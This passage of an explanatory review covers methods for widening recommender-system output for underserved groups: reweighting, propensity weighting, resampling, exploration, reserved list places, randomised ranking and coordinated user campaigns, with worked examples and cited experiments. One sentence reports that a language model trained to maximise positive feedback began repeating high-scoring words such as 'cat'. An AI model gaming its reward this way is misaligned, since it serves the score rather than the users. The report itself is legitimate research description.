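Suppose 90 people all like the same 10 films and another 10 people all like the same 40 films. Without weights, the two patterns contribute 90 × 10 = 900 and 10 × 40 = 400, so a model with room for only one pattern keeps the majority's. The weights divide these figures by √90 and √10, which gives about 95 and 126, so the model keeps the minority's pattern and the 90 people lose their recommendations. In the original 90/10 example, where the majority shares 90 items and the minority only 10, the weighted figures are 854 and 32, so the model still keeps the majority's pattern. The method therefore helps a small group only if its members have enough items in common.

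A stronger correction is to rescale every item's column to the same length before looking for patterns. Liu and colleagues prove that, for one simplified kind of table, this overcorrects, keeping only the patterns of unpopular items, while ordinary PCA keeps only those of popular items and Item-Weighted PCA keeps half of each.

With 32 dimensions, Item-Weighted PCA found 51.7 per cent more of the held-out items than ordinary PCA on the small Last.fm dataset and 16 per cent more on a sample of 1,200 MovieLens films. Ordinary PCA is a simple baseline, however, and more advanced recommenders performed about as well as Item-Weighted PCA. The new method's main practical drawback is computing time. Liu and colleagues give an upper limit on this time that grows with the number of items to the power 5.5, so doubling the catalogue multiplies the limit by about 45. Their largest test had 1,529 items.

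### Reweighting by the chance of being observed

Neither of these methods corrects for ratings that are missing because people never saw the item. Inverse propensity weighting does, by dividing each recorded rating's error by the chance that the rating would be recorded:

Σ over recorded ratings of (rᵤᵢ − r̂ᵤᵢ)² / P(rating recorded)

If the chance is one in ten, a recorded rating counts ten times, standing in for the nine that are missing.

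The course site showed physics to 80 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, and everyone who saw it rated it. Weighting each man's rating by 1.25 and each woman's by 10 makes each group count as 100 ratings. With a penalty of λ = 10, the weights raise the share of each group's difference from the average that the model keeps, from 89 per cent for men and 50 per cent for women to 91 per cent for both.

However, weighting adds no information to the ten ratings. If half of all women would like physics, the share among ten raters typically misses that figure by 16 percentage points, and the weighted model treats the result as if it came from 100 people. The method also assumes that the women who rated physics resemble those who did not. If the ten had sought the course out because they already liked science, the model would overestimate how much other women would like it. And if the site had shown physics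 to no women, there would be no ratings to weight.

### Resampling by group

Repeating a small group's data is a simpler way to give it more influence. In the 90/10 example with a nuclear-norm penalty of 5, the minority's scores for its own items fall to 0.5. If the service enters each minority user nine times, the minority's singular value rises from 10 to √(90 × 10) = 30. The penalty reduces it to 25, so the scores fall only to 25/30, or 0.83.

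Copying also repeats whatever is unusual or mistaken in the group's data and preserves imbalances within the group. In Yao and Huang's simulated student body, one woman in five enjoys science, and copying every woman's record leaves that share unchanged.

Boratto, Fenu and Marras (2021), in *Interplay between Upsampling and Regularization for Provider Fairness in Recommender Systems*, tested resampling for two groups of suppliers, women who direct films in MovieLens 10M and women who teach on an online course platform. They added data by repeating real interactions with these women's items, inventing new ones at random, or inventing new ones that favoured the women's more popular items. Ranking accuracy tended to fall as they added more data, and it fell most with the randomly invented interactions. On the course data, though, small additions sometimes raised accuracy.

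Adding too much data reversed the imbalance, so that items made by women were overrepresented relative to their share of the catalogue, while adding too little left a gap. On MovieLens, raising women's share of interactions to match their share of the catalogue did not close the gap in predicted scores, so Boratto and colleagues added a training penalty on the remaining difference. A service therefore cannot work out the right amount of copying from the data alone and has to check the resulting lists. The experiment concerns who makes the items, so it does not show whether resampling would widen the range of items recommended to women.

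### Exploring categories that users have not tried

Exploration collects new ratings, which reweighting and resampling cannot do. The service reserves some places in its list for items outside a user's history, records the response and retrains on it. Suppose a course site puts a physics course fifth in the list for 1,000 women, and each woman has an 80 per cent chance of continuing from one place to the next. About 410 of them would look at the course. If they all rated it, the site could estimate the share who like it to within about 2.5 percentage points. With only ten ratings, the estimate would be within about 16 points.

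Choosing the items at random would waste many of these places. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more selective system on a short-video platform with billions of users. The system groups videos into topics and represents each user by two topics from their recent history. One language model proposes topics that are new to the user. A second ranks the proposals by how people with the same two topics responded to them, and an ordinary recommender picks videos from the highest-ranked topics. The researchers divided the work between two models after a single model, trained to maximise positive feedback, began to repeat words that scored well, such as "cat" and "toys".

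In live tests, the two-model system showed a larger share of videos from untried topics than any other recommender on the platform. Its recommendations were slightly less novel than those of the first model alone, but users responded better to the videos and took up more new interests. This is good evidence that people will accept some unfamiliar items if the system chooses them well.

The system may still fail to recommend the categories a group is missing, because it favours new topics that similar users have liked. In one of the paper's examples, people interested in photography and dogs preferred wildlife documentaries to boats. A student who takes literature courses might be offered history long before physics. If students like her usually skip physics when they see it, the second model will rank it even lower.

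*Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports a live test on 10 per cent of users of the Chinese shopping app Dewu. The new system used a month of searches to predict up to 16 further interests for each user, found 40 items for each interest and added them to the pool of candidates. The test's two measures of novelty rose by 4.62 and 4.85 per cent. The app's existing methods also began to find more novel items, which suggests that they were learning from users' responses to the new ones. The comparison is loose because it is between items retrieved in the test group and items shown in the control group.

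Better targeting can also reduce the amount of exploration needed. In a live experiment in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025), an improved system for introducing new items used fewer exploratory views, yet more items became available for recommendation and users were more satisfied with the ones they tried.

Wider exposure may serve some users worse than others, however. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) finds that more novelty tends to stop helping users with short histories sooner than it stops helping others. If women have used a service less than men, giving everyone the same amount of exploration could serve women worse. A service could show users with short histories fewer unfamiliar items at first, but it would then take longer to learn what they like.

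### Reserving places in the list

Re-ranking changes the list without changing the predictions. The simplest version sets a minimum, such as two science courses in every ten. The service fills the required places with the highest-scoring science courses and the rest with the best remaining courses. Wu and colleagues cite a stricter method that guarantees a minimum share at every point in the list, so a service can't put all the required items at the bottom.

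Suppose a student's ten highest-scoring literature courses have predicted ratings of 4.8, 4.7, 4.7, 4.6, 4.6, 4.5, 4.5, 4.4, 4.4 and 4.3 stars, and her two highest-scoring science courses have 3.4 and 3.2. Without a floor on science courses, her list of ten is all literature, and its ratings add up to 45.5 stars. If the list must include at least two science courses, they replace the last two literature courses, and the total falls by 2.1 stars, or 4.6 per cent.

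The loss is smaller if we account for readers who stop partway down the list. As before, each reader has an 80 per cent chance of moving on to the next place. Suppose also that one in ten students with this record would enjoy science, and that each time such a student looks at a science course, she has a 50 per cent chance of realising it. The last column shows how many of these students would discover their interest within ten visits, if each visit showed new courses and gave an independent chance of discovery.

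| List | Predicted score given up, weighted by attention | Chance of seeing a science course per visit | Interested students who discover it in ten visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Science in places 9 and 10 | 1.5% | 17% | 71% |
| Science in places 5 and 10 | 2.8% | 41% | 93% |

The first floor would lead about seven of every 100 students to discover an interest in science, and the second would lead about nine. The other ninety would gain nothing, and every list they saw would include two courses that suit them less well. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a new interest in science matters to the students who find one. The service could also remove the floor for anyone who has passed over several science courses, so that the ninety would see fewer of these less suitable courses.

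The calculation assumes that the model accurately predicts which science courses would suit the student best. Boratto and colleagues point out that re-ranking methods often treat predicted scores as unbiased when they are not. If a low-rank model has dropped the student's taste for science, its scores for science courses may all be close to zero, and the courses chosen to meet the floor would then be almost arbitrary. A service could instead fill the places with introductory courses or with the courses that beginners rate highest.

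If the floor applies to every user, it would not change the lists of men who are already shown two science courses. Ensuring that these men also see literature courses would require a separate floor.

### Randomised ranking

A service can also vary the order at random instead of reserving places. The Plackett–Luce method fills a list one place at a time, choosing from the remaining items with probability proportional to exp(score/β). The temperature, β, controls how much the scores matter. If two courses have scores of 4.4 and 3.4, the first is about 3,000 times as likely as the second to be chosen next when β is 1/8, 2.7 times when β is 1 and 1.13 times when β is 8.

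Wu and colleagues tested this on recommenders trained on MovieLens 1M, with temperatures from 1/8 to 8. They split each of their six exposure measures into disparity, how far exposure departs from that of a completely random ranking, and relevance, how well it matches the target. Raising the temperature lowered both on all six measures, so a service can use it to choose how much relevance to give up for more even exposure.

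Randomness is also an inefficient way to add items from one particular category. Wu and colleagues shuffled only each user's top 100 films, a common way to save computing time. If a student's top 100 courses include five in science, even ten courses drawn from them completely at random would contain half a science course on average, compared with two under the floor. If the top 100 include no science courses, shuffling them cannot add one at any temperature.

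Training can direct the variation better. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues trained matrix factorisation to minimise

II-F + α × GG-F

where α sets the weight of the group-level measure. To make this trainable, they added random noise to the scores, replaced exact ranks with smooth approximations and averaged over 100 sampled rankings. On both MovieLens 100K and MovieLens 1M, setting α to 1 instead of 0 reduced GG-F significantly without a statistically significant change in II-F or NDCG. The first improvements in group exposure were therefore cheap, though larger values of α cost more. The target came from recorded ratings, so this training would not introduce a group to a category in which it had no recorded interest.

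### Readers who act together

Users can also change the data themselves. On TikTok, readers have organised campaigns to engage with books by marginalised authors, hoping the platform will recommend those books more widely. In a survey of 100 people for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 32 said they had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence what others see.

Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata analyse when this works. In their model, some majority users rate a niche item higher than they think it deserves. The increase must be large enough to lift the minority's pattern above the recommender's cutoff, but small enough that the recommender does not classify these majority users as minority users. Within that range, recommendations improve for some minority users and get worse for nobody.

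They then simulated a campaign on the Goodreads data, using the language-model recommender that almost always preferred popular books. They chose ten niche books from 2015, each by a different author. The participants were a random 80 per cent of the training users who had shelved one of the 30 most popular books and none of the ten niche ones. In each participant's data, one of the niche books replaced the less popular of the two books the model was learning to predict. The researchers also added earlier books by one, three or seven of the ten authors to each participant's history, and trained a new model on each version.

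| Training data | Both books right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 98.8% |
| Campaign, one added author | 64.8% | 98.6% |
| Campaign, three added authors | 65.1% | 98.7% |
| Campaign, seven added authors | 64.0% | 98.6% |

Before the campaign, the model picked each of the ten books for between 7 and 58 per cent of the test readers who had shelved it. Afterwards, it picked each one for 90 to 100 per cent. The share of readers with at least one right answer fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points, and the share with both right fell by 1.8 to 2.9 points. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as minimal based on the first measure, which is a lenient test because random picks would get at least one right 83 per cent of the time.

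The improvement may also come partly from recommending the ten books to everybody. The test of the niche books included only readers who had shelved them, so a model that always picked these books would have scored 100 per cent. To rule this out, the researchers would have to offer the same books to readers who did not want them. Most real campaigns could also expect far less than 80 per cent participation. The researchers think smaller campaigns would work too, but they did not test any.

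### What offline tests leave out

Most of these losses in accuracy were measured in offline tests, which check predictions against hidden past ratings. Suppose a student's hidden ratings are all for literature courses, and a service replaces two of those courses on her list of ten with science courses. Her precision at 10 falls by 0.2 whether or not she would have liked the science courses, because the test counts any course missing from her hidden ratings as a mistake.

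The choice of test data can reverse the conclusion about whether a method works. Lin and colleagues tested their spectral-norm penalty both on a random sample of the recorded data and on a sample in which every item appeared about equally often. The table shows the NDCG scores.

| Dataset | Random sample, no penalty | Random sample, penalty | Balanced sample, no penalty | Balanced sample, penalty |
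|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.357 | 0.386 | 0.149 | 0.175 |
| Douban | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Yelp | 0.042 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Gowalla | 0.118 | 0.134 | 0.044 | 0.070 |
| Globo | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.003 | 0.026 |

On Globo, the penalty slightly lowered accuracy in the first test and raised it ninefold in the second. The balanced sample is also biased, because it contains more unpopular items than people actually chose, so it favours any method that recommends them.

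A fairer test uses ratings of items that people were shown at random. Lin and colleagues tested the penalty on two small datasets of this kind, and it raised NDCG from 0.667 to 0.679 on one and from 0.555 to 0.587 on the other. Such data are scarce because a service has to show people random items to collect them.

Percentages from different experiments are not comparable, even when each test is sound. Item-Weighted PCA improved recall by 51.7 per cent over a basic method, while the DEE penalty worsened RMSE by about 1 per cent. To compare the remedies, a researcher would have to apply them to the same model and report the same measures for each user group.

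### Whether people want the wider list

Offline tests cannot show how people respond to recommendations they have never received. In *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), more than 200 college students judged recommendations of college majors. The researchers had trained the recommender on the Facebook likes of 16,619 people. To remove the influence of gender, they subtracted the average man's vector from the average woman's to get a "gender direction", then removed the part of each user's vector that lay along it. If the gender direction were the first coordinate, a user's vector of (0.8, 0.5) would become (0, 0.5).

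In offline tests, the adjusted recommender was fairer and no less accurate than one that based its suggestions on the choices of people of the same gender. But the students on average preferred the gender-based version, and whether they accepted a suggested career was related to how unequal they thought its gender balance was. Similarly, women in the experiment by Krause and colleagues preferred course recommendations from an ordinary model to adjusted ones. The offline tests of the career recommender overrated the adjustment because they did not measure whether people would accept the suggestions.

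Both studies recorded how people reacted to a list, but not what happened after they tried something on it. The live experiments on video and shopping observed behaviour, but they averaged their reported gains over all users and counted any new interest. Few experiments of either kind, and hardly any from 2025 or 2026, test whether a group takes up a category that its recommendations had left out. A course site could test this by including at least two science courses in the recommendations for a random half of its students, then comparing how many women in each half enrol in a science course, finish it and choose another.
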